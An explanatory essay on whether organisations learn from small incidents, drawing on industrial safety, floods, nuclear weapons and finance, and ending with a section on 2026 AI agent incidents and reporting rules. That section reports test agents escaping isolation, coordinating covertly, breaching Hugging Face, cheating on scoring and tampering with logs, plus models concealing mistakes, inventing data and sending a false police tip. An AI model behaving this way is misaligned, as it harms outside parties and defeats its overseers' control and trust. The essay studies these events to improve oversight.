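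The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is weak. Rebbitt's *Pyramid Power* (2014) says that Heinrich's data no longer exist and that his definitions of serious and minor injuries are unclear. According to *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), nobody knows whether the records came from one workplace or a whole industry. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports an objection from Fred Manuele, Heinrich's best-known critic, that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without saying why. Later researchers found very different ratios. In British figures that Rebbitt reproduces, oil production had 126 harmless incidents for every injury serious enough to report, and construction had 3,569.

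It matters more whether small and large accidents share causes, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used federal records of more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. More serious incidents also predicted deaths better than less serious ones, as the triangle implies, although this depended on how the researchers classified severity.

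That makes minor incidents a useful warning, but doesn't prove that they have the same causes as deaths. A badly run mine may have many of both for separate reasons. The study also counted every fatal accident, including those that killed a single miner, so it is weak evidence about explosions that kill dozens.

Rebbitt cites contrary evidence from construction. Mendeloff and Burns found that American states with low rates of non-fatal injury in the industry tended to have high death rates. Poor reporting may explain this, because an employer can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than a death.

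Manuele called Heinrich's ratio a work of fiction. Paul Difford, another safety specialist, replied that no one could prove Heinrich wrong without the original data, but he also doubted that cutting minor injuries would cut major ones in proportion. Difford thought Heinrich's real advice was to look for common causes when investigating accidents, and that readers had focused on the triangle instead. The Campbell Institute, an American workplace safety organisation, takes a similar position. According to Wolters Kluwer's *classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, the Institute argues that only some near misses could have killed anyone, and that these have different causes from the rest.

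A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and falls a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and 10 leaks of flammable liquid, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a fatal explosion. The expected number of fatal accidents per year is:

300 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.13

Now the managers halve the number of slips while the number of leaks rises by half:

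150 × 0.0001 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.165

The refinery has cut its incidents almost in half, from 310 to 165, but it should now expect about 27 percent more fatal accidents. An explosion can also kill many more people than a fall.

### The best injury rate in Texas City's history

In July 2004 the managers of BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, told a visiting executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Eight months later an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

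On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that processes ingredients for petrol. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the operators' screen showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed about 120 feet from the vent system.

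An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, and the official American rate leaves out deaths. Three people died in accidents at Texas City in 2004, the year of the "best ever" rate. BP also counted leaks and other accidental releases, which are much more relevant to explosions. These rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but BP did not use that figure to manage the refinery.

Other warnings had been even closer. During the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP investigated only two of them as safety problems and recorded others as environmental releases or not at all.

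After three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP engineers published an article warning that injury statistics were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. One of them was the Texas City manager responsible for process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases). But the CSB found that several BP managers, including senior executives, knew or understood little about what had happened at Grangemouth. BP's refining leaders considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

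Workers at the refinery were much less confident. Consultants who surveyed more than 1,000 of them in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. False confidence was strongest among executives who knew the refinery mainly through its figures. The federal workplace safety agency had a similar weakness, because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

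Better figures on leaks might not have prevented the explosion on their own, because managers would still have needed money to repair the equipment. BP had cut spending at Texas City for years, and in late 2004 its refining leaders asked for another 25 percent cut. The refinery's manager got less than half of that money restored. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published twenty years after the explosion, connects it with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

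### When the second flood is bigger than the first

A large event may overwhelm whatever people built after a small one, even if both have the same cause. Floods and droughts are a good test of this because they recur in the same places.

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. Local experts and a central team scored the change from the first event to the second, on a scale from −2 to +2, in physical severity (hazard), how many people and how much property were in its way (exposure), how easily these came to harm (vulnerability), and the resulting damage.

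People had generally learned something, since vulnerability fell between the two events in 80 percent of the pairs. But whether the damage also fell depended heavily on the size of the second event, as these counts from the study show.

| Hazard of the second event | Pairs | Less damage | About the same | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or smaller | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Slightly greater | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
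| Much greater | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Jakarta had a severe river flood in 2007 and a somewhat smaller one in 2013. In between, Indonesia created a national disaster agency, mapped the areas at risk and trained residents. Deaths fell from 79 to 38, and damage from €1.3 billion to €0.76 billion.

Malmö, Sweden, had a rainstorm of a size expected about once every 24 years, and then in 2014 one expected about once every 135 years. The sewers could not carry the water away, and damage rose from about €6 million in the first storm to €66 million in the second. Cape Town had a two-year drought in 2003–04, added a large dam in 2009, and then had a four-year drought that almost emptied its water reserves.

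Kreibich and colleagues give two reasons for this pattern. Levees, sewers and reservoirs may stop helping once an event exceeds their design limits, as at the French nuclear plant whose sea walls were too low. And after a disaster, people usually prepare for a similar one. Levees can also encourage more building on the land behind them, so more property is at risk when one fails.

Only two pairs had a more severe second event that did less damage. The Danube's peak flow at one measuring station was about 30 percent higher in the 2013 flood than in the 2002 flood, but damage in Germany and Austria fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion. The two countries had spent about €3.6 billion on flood protection, reorganised their warning services and improved forecasts. Barcelona invested heavily in its drains after a flood in 1995, and damage in 2018 was about a tenth as high. Barcelona may be a weaker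 example than it looks, because the 45 millimetres of rain in 2018 fell over 21 hours, which gave the drains more time than in 1995, when 38 millimetres fell in four hours.

Both successes involved a hazard only slightly greater than before. No place in the study reduced its damage when the second event was much worse. Earlier experience may still have helped in those cases, because a much bigger flood would normally do more damage, and the study could not measure how bad the second event would have been if nobody had prepared. Cape Town, for example, would have had even less water without its new dam. The scores also involve judgement, and seven pairs is a small sample. Still, the results are strong evidence that protection that works well against familiar events can fall short against much more severe ones.

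### Can organisations learn their way to safety?

Floods are fairly simple, but in a nuclear plant or an air defence system, a disaster can also develop in a way that nobody has imagined. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations that run such systems can learn enough from small failures to avoid large ones.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run them. He called a system *complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see, and *tightly coupled* if one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. A nuclear plant is both, while a university is complex but loosely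 coupled, because a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working.

If Perrow was right, past incidents are of limited use because the next accident will combine different failures. New safeguards may not help much either, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. He also thought these systems make contradictory demands on operators, who need freedom to respond to surprises but must follow central instructions exactly because the systems are tightly coupled.

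The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow, since none of these weapons had ever exploded by accident or started a war, but he still found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it signalled the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

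Sagan's most telling example is a safeguard that could have caused a false warning of attack. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring the base's missile-warning radar so that the United States would know whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. If a bomb had gone off in the crash, it could have destroyed both the base and the aircraft watching it, which would have looked like an attack. Sagan also found that military organisations learned less than they could have, because officers had reasons to explain away mistakes and secrecy kept outsiders from checking.

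Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do very dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. They studied the FAA's air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck with a mostly very young crew that changes all the time. The researchers found that the crew trained constantly, several people checked each critical step, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. When the pace increased, authority moved from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem. This was their best answer to Perrow, because it showed an organisation switching between central control and local judgement.

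The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with the Berkeley group, described the habits of mind behind this. The CSB's Texas City report summarises some of them as preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and close attention to operations. In one of Weick's examples, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

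Sagan and high-reliability theorists can cite much of the same evidence. To Sagan, the incident in Wisconsin shows how close the Air Force came to launching nuclear weapons by mistake. A high-reliability theorist could point out that an officer stopped the planes. The record of near misses alone isn't enough to determine how much luck that took.

Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example, fits his theory less well than it first appears, because engineers already understood the danger from an earlier event at Davis-Besse and the industry could have prevented the accident by warning other plants. Sagan's explanation, that organisations have their own reasons not to learn, fits these facts better than the idea that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

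The high-reliability research has a different weakness, because it studied organisations that get a great deal of practice at the same task. A carrier crew, for example, may land a hundred aircraft in a day. Diablo Canyon and the FAA, both studied by the Berkeley group, later had trouble outside their routine, the first with its emergency fuel supply and the second with the helicopter route near Washington. Neither case shows that the researchers were wrong about daily operations, and La Porte and his colleagues never claimed that these organisations made no errors or that others could easily copy them.

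Knowing the theory is also not enough. In 2004 managers at Texas City used it to analyse a fire that had caused $30 million of damage, and concluded that pressure at work had led people to miss early signs of trouble. That August, seven months before the explosion, the process safety manager told the plant's managers to stay preoccupied with failure, because major accidents are so rare that they are easy to ignore.

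### The four precedents side by side

The arguments so far suggest several factors that might determine whether experience carries over. The table compares aviation, nuclear power, finance and East Asian public health on these factors.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Finance | SARS and COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier event and later crisis | Near misses, then crashes | Three Mile Island, then Fukushima | Long-Term Capital Management, then 2008 | SARS (in South Korea, MERS), then COVID-19 |
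| Relative size | No deaths, then up to 189 in one crash | Half of one core melted, then three cores and a mass evacuation | A $3.6 billion rescue, then a $700 billion rescue fund | 774 SARS deaths worldwide, then about 7 million recorded COVID-19 deaths |
| Shared cause | Often the same mistake or fault | Partly: loss of cooling, but from a flood | Largely: heavy borrowing and funding that could disappear | Related viruses, but COVID-19 spread before symptoms |
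| How painful the first event was | Near misses: hardly. Crashes: very | Very in the United States, much less in Japan | Very for the fund's owners, much less for its lenders | Very, in most of the region |
| Who could act on reports | The FAA and airlines, but not NASA | Operators and the NRC, with pressure from INPO; in Japan, TEPCO and its regulator | Several regulators, none covering the whole system | National health agencies; in Wuhan, local officials held back the news |
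| Speed of change | Mostly slow | Slow | Fast | New virus and variants, fairly stable institutions |
| Was capacity kept funded? | Yes | Yes in the United States; Japan lacked severe-accident training | Yes for deposit insurance and emergency lending | Mostly |
| Result | Far fewer crashes, but some known dangers remained | No American meltdown since, but Fukushima still happened | Prevention failed, response was much better | Few deaths in 2020, later failures where old methods did not fit |

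SARS seems to have helped East Asia handle COVID-19, even though COVID-19 killed roughly 9,000 times as many people. Based on the flood study, we would expect East Asia to have done worst of all, because the gap in size was greatest there. The likely reason it didn't is that an epidemic starts small, and governments that acted early could keep their own outbreak within the range they had handled before. Taiwan had seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of June 2020, fewer than its 37 from SARS. The methods used against SARS began to fail when an outbreak grew too large for them, as in Singapore's dormitories, or when containment ended, as in Hong Kong. By contrast, nobody can stop a flood from growing by reacting quickly. Relative size therefore matters most when a crisis arrives at full strength, or when people notice it late.

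Experience with small events helps prevent large ones when both have the same cause. Aviation's greatest successes came from removing specific hazards that had already caused crashes, while experience from Three Mile Island did little to protect reactors from a tsunami. But people also need a reason to act on what they learn, and a shared cause doesn't give them one. The financial crises of 1998 and 2008 had a great deal in common, yet the banks that did badly in the first tended to do badly in the second.

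A small event can give an institution a reason to change if it hurts the people able to make the changes. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of Three Mile Island because another accident could have ruined them all. Long-Term Capital Management's lenders had less reason to change, since they had a few bad weeks and then got out in an orderly way. Mainland China is the hardest case to fit this pattern. SARS hit it harder than anywhere else, yet its hospitals reported COVID-19 no faster. The leaders hurt by SARS were in Beijing, while the local officials who received the first reports were more afraid of passing on bad news.

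Someone must also be able to act on what people report. INPO can threaten a company's insurance, and the FDIC can close a bank over a weekend. NASA's reporting system works without such power, so the body that collects reports doesn't have to be the one that acts. The FAA is the strongest example of authority not being enough. It had the information and the authority to ground the 737 MAX or move the helicopter route, but it waited. Formal power seems to do little when using it would disrupt ordinary business and nothing terrible has happened yet.

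Slow change gives people time to learn, as Downer argues about airliners. Finance changed too fast for this, and by 2008 the main danger had moved from hedge funds to the banks themselves. But Fukushima's oldest reactor had been running for forty years, and its owner still did not make good enough use of that time or of a warning about its backup power. Slow change may not always be necessary either, since commercial jets with computerised controls changed a lot and still became safer after some early crashes.

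The capacities that lasted best were usually those people used in ordinary times. The FDIC's routine for handling failed banks still worked in 2008, while Canada's emergency masks expired in storage. Regular use keeps staff in practice and makes a budget easier to defend. Hong Kong fits this pattern least well. It had kept its means of containing COVID-19, but these could not make up for the low vaccination rate among older people once containment failed.

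Every condition has a serious exception, then, and none of them guarantees a good result.

### How far to trust the comparison

Four cases are too few to separate this many possible explanations. Anyone who knows how a case ended can find some feature that seems to explain it, and hindsight can also bias the judgements in the table, such as how painful an event was. Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because fewer things differ. For example, Washington Mutual and Lehman failed in the same month, under the same government, but only Washington Mutual was covered by a practised routine. This comparison is still imperfect, because Lehman was also more entangled with other firms.

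Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who starts from the disaster can find the memo that predicted it, but people at the time had to sort through many warnings that came to nothing, as the NRC did before Three Mile Island. To judge how well a warning predicts disaster, we also need to count similar warnings that were not followed by one. Yorio and Moore did this by including mines and years without any deaths. Nobody has done the same for unheeded memos in aviation or banking.

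The choice of cases could also make learning look rarer than it is. Nuclear power and finance are in the table because each had a famous catastrophe, and a field that learned from its small failures and never had one would be easy to overlook. Case selection could also make learning look more common than it is, because researchers tend to start with an unusually bad event, and the next one is likely to be milder even if nobody learns anything. In the flood study, damage fell in 20 pairs of events, and in 18 of those the second hazard was no more severe than the first. Vulnerability fell in all 20, so learning probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

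Some of the results may be due to general state capacity rather than learning from incidents. Japan's low death rate from COVID-19 is one sign of this. The two flood successes were also in rich countries that could spend heavily on drains, forecasts and levees. Money and competent officials make it easier to put any lesson into practice effectively.

But this explanation cannot account for the differences within one country. The United States had a celebrated aviation safety system, a nuclear industry that improved greatly after 1979, bank regulators who failed to see the 2008 crisis coming, and a health service that could not supply enough working tests in February 2020. Its agencies differ in skill and funding, so capacity could still be part of the answer, but even a single agency could do well on one problem and badly on another. The FAA helped make American airliners much safer, but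 it left the helicopter route at Reagan airport in place until after the collision.

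## What happens now after an AI incident?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. An *agent* is a program in which an AI model carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each step. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

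OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, and they searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

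### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Agents have overloaded an internal software service, so OpenAI opens a security incident. It later rebuilds the service, which happens to erase the messages |
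| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring flags suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

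The people who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. They fixed a security fault and let the tests resume. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning at Babcock & Wilcox had also stayed in one part of the company.

OpenAI already had monitors that read the models' written reasoning during many of its training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

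### A smaller problem that OpenAI handled better

On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it published an account of an earlier problem, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The problem involved a model built to work on difficult tasks for very long periods. A limited number of staff were using it under supervision. In one case they told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it published them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

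OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause the work, since actions that look harmless separately can together do something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

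OpenAI presented this as evidence for *iterative deployment*, releasing systems gradually and learning from what goes wrong. The process was good because people noticed the problem while the harm was small, stopped, made changes and tested them before starting again. But OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself. It described all the actions that the safeguards missed as "low-severity", including a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this grade, but people also tend to judge a near miss by how it ended.

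OpenAI had already learned from this experience that a persistent model might look for ways around its restrictions, but in July it still ran its security tests with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers. It has since found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test.

### Who investigated the breach

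Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 recorded actions. OpenAI investigated its own part with the security company CrowdStrike and said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review (OpenAI, 2026). It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that outside investigation. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove information from their report, but they state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. In a separate summary, Greenblatt says that OpenAI set the period they investigated. It began well after the first signs in May and ended on 13 July, so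 it excluded the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

The investigation was still useful. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and had worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their answers, and tried to tamper with logs. A company that only wanted good publicity might not have let outsiders report these findings.

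But six days were not enough to explain why the models behaved this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI did not have to allow any of this.

In the autumn, the European Union's AI Office opened an investigation into the breach, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

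### What changed, and what happened again

After the breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models. It built stronger barriers between its agents and the internet, and required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and testing where they can use tools. It also clarified who must respond to an alert and who can stop a training run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

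On 20 September, after many of these changes, an agent in a training run again got out of its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If this is correct, detection was much faster than in July, when agents were active for days before an alert led anyone to investigate, but stopping the agent was still slow. It is unclear whether the September alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

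In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations, including METR, access to some of its internal models, training data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR will examine alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring in the company's largest training run of this kind. The organisations have more access than the July investigators had, but it still depends on OpenAI's agreement. The access is for assessing how well the company's safeguards work in general, and does not give anyone the right to investigate the next incident.

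### Companies decide what to disclose

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI announced in September for disclosing future incidents. Any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other organisations, have no fixed time limit. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

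OpenAI published six more incidents at the same time. In some, models had concealed mistakes or invented data, and in others they had uploaded files to public websites. The earliest dated from the previous October. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed incidents as systematically or as often as it should have. Later that month OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' activity and was still reviewing past cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

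Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 9 October it reported more cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice version of an American visa form, but it submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real website. None went any further. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam.

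Anthropic said these cases had done little harm, and it cut off live web access for all its internal tests. The Philadelphia police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) says that the company notified the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to report it. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the nine days.

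In Australia a deadline might have helped more. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

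### What the law requires

No U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report this kind of incident, so the main reporting duties come from state and European Union law.

| Law | When reporting duties start | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases |
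| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025 | Without undue delay |

Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under the state's SB 53, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, which the breach did not. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

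One part of the definition does not require anyone to be harmed. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, so this part arguably applied, but whether the breach showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

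New York and Illinois will require faster reports but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met it. The shorter deadlines will therefore make little difference to incidents like this one. New York has at least prepared to enforce its law, opening an online portal for developers, and its attorney general has announced a dedicated AI unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

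The European rule is also unclear about cybersecurity breaches. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, which the law defines as deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach, but the AI Office opened its investigation because it judged the disclosure insufficient.

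California may go further under proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says they would also require independent safety testing throughout a model's development. The proposals are not yet law. In Britain, a House of Commons committee has listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the country's protections.

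### Washington asks for reports

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the force then asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a way for companies to report incidents to the federal government. The White House called disclosure a requirement, but no law backs it, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

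On 16 October three federal agencies published more detailed guidance: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives its two central definitions:

- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight.
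- A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Unlike the state laws, these definitions apply whether or not anyone outside the company was harmed, so they would cover the visa applications as well as the Hugging Face breach. They exclude cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance asks companies to preserve evidence, find the root cause and check their safeguards before restarting an agent. It also invites them to send information about incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible.

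The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that about half of the roughly 30 cases disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing such an agent. Mitiga sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Hugging Face did have to detect and contain the attack without any warning from OpenAI.

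### An incomplete system

By the end of November 2026 most parts of an incident reporting system existed in some form, but few of them were compulsory.

| Part of the system | Position |
|---|---|
| Reports to a government of the most serious harm | Compulsory in California and the EU, and soon in New York and Illinois |
| Reports of near misses | Voluntary |
| Notice to the people affected | The White House demands it, without a clear federal law |
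| Independent investigation | Not guaranteed; companies invite investigators, and authorities step in case by case |
| Protection for companies that report early | Missing |
| A common format for reports | Voluntary federal definitions, but no agreed standard |
| A check that companies have fixed the problem | No routine duty |

Public databases also record AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with an entry on the Hugging Face breach. But a database of publicly known cases can't include near misses that companies keep to themselves.

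GovAI's brief, published in September, recommends fixes for most of the weak points in the table. It would make reporting near misses compulsory, and reporting would cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is when the breach happened. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and share lessons across the industry, and someone would check that the changes had been made. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. This could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it announced an attack without knowing where it had come from.

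In a plan summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate AI incidents. Investigators could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, investigators could open a case only under clear conditions, would have to limit it to the incident, and would keep some information confidential.

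Such a body would solve the problem of access, because it could look beyond 13 July without OpenAI's permission. It would not by itself make companies act on its findings. The NTSB cannot force the FAA to follow its recommendations either, and the FAA removed the helicopter route near Washington only after a collision.

### The case against reporting everything

Broad mandatory reporting could make companies less honest. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. That helps other companies prevent a repeat, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The complaint in California's lawsuit, for example, uses what OpenAI told investigators against the company. A company that expects this may ask its lawyers to write the report, or may look less closely for incidents. American pilots faced a similar choice until NASA's reporting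 system gave them confidentiality and some protection from punishment. GovAI proposes to test a comparable *safe harbour*, which would give AI companies some legal protection if they report early and openly.

This is a good argument for protecting reports, but a weaker one against requiring them. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had published only about a third of the cases it described to investigators. Legal risk is a problem for voluntary disclosure too, because companies can leave out whatever might hurt them.

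A low threshold could also produce too many reports to use. OpenAI has said that some of the incidents it publishes may turn out to be isolated oddities. Near misses are harder to define than injuries, and two companies might count the same event differently. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that disclosure will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents. They think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, but they propose making reporting cheaper and setting standards rather than abandoning it.

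They also doubt that rules for the largest developers cover enough of the danger. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller models can also run agents, and developers cannot see what a model does once people download it and run it themselves. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A mandate could therefore produce many reports about a few companies and very little information about everyone else.

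Another objection is that governments would be writing rules before anyone knows what a good report looks like. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that private practice usually comes before regulation. Insurers paid for ship inspections and tests of electrical devices long before governments regulated them. He cites an incident in October, when the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and they tried to attack the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Both organisations voluntarily published accounts of the incident, and Epoch proposed standards for future tests. As Neely admits, two reports are weak evidence, and both organisations wanted to look open. They also both knew about the incident, so neither could keep it quiet alone. A company doesn't face that pressure when an agent misbehaves internally and nobody outside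 notices.

Publishing a detailed report too soon might help attackers before the affected organisation has repaired its systems. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's October report asked Anthropic not to name them. These concerns are a reason to delay public disclosure, but not to withhold the report from a regulator who can read it in confidence.

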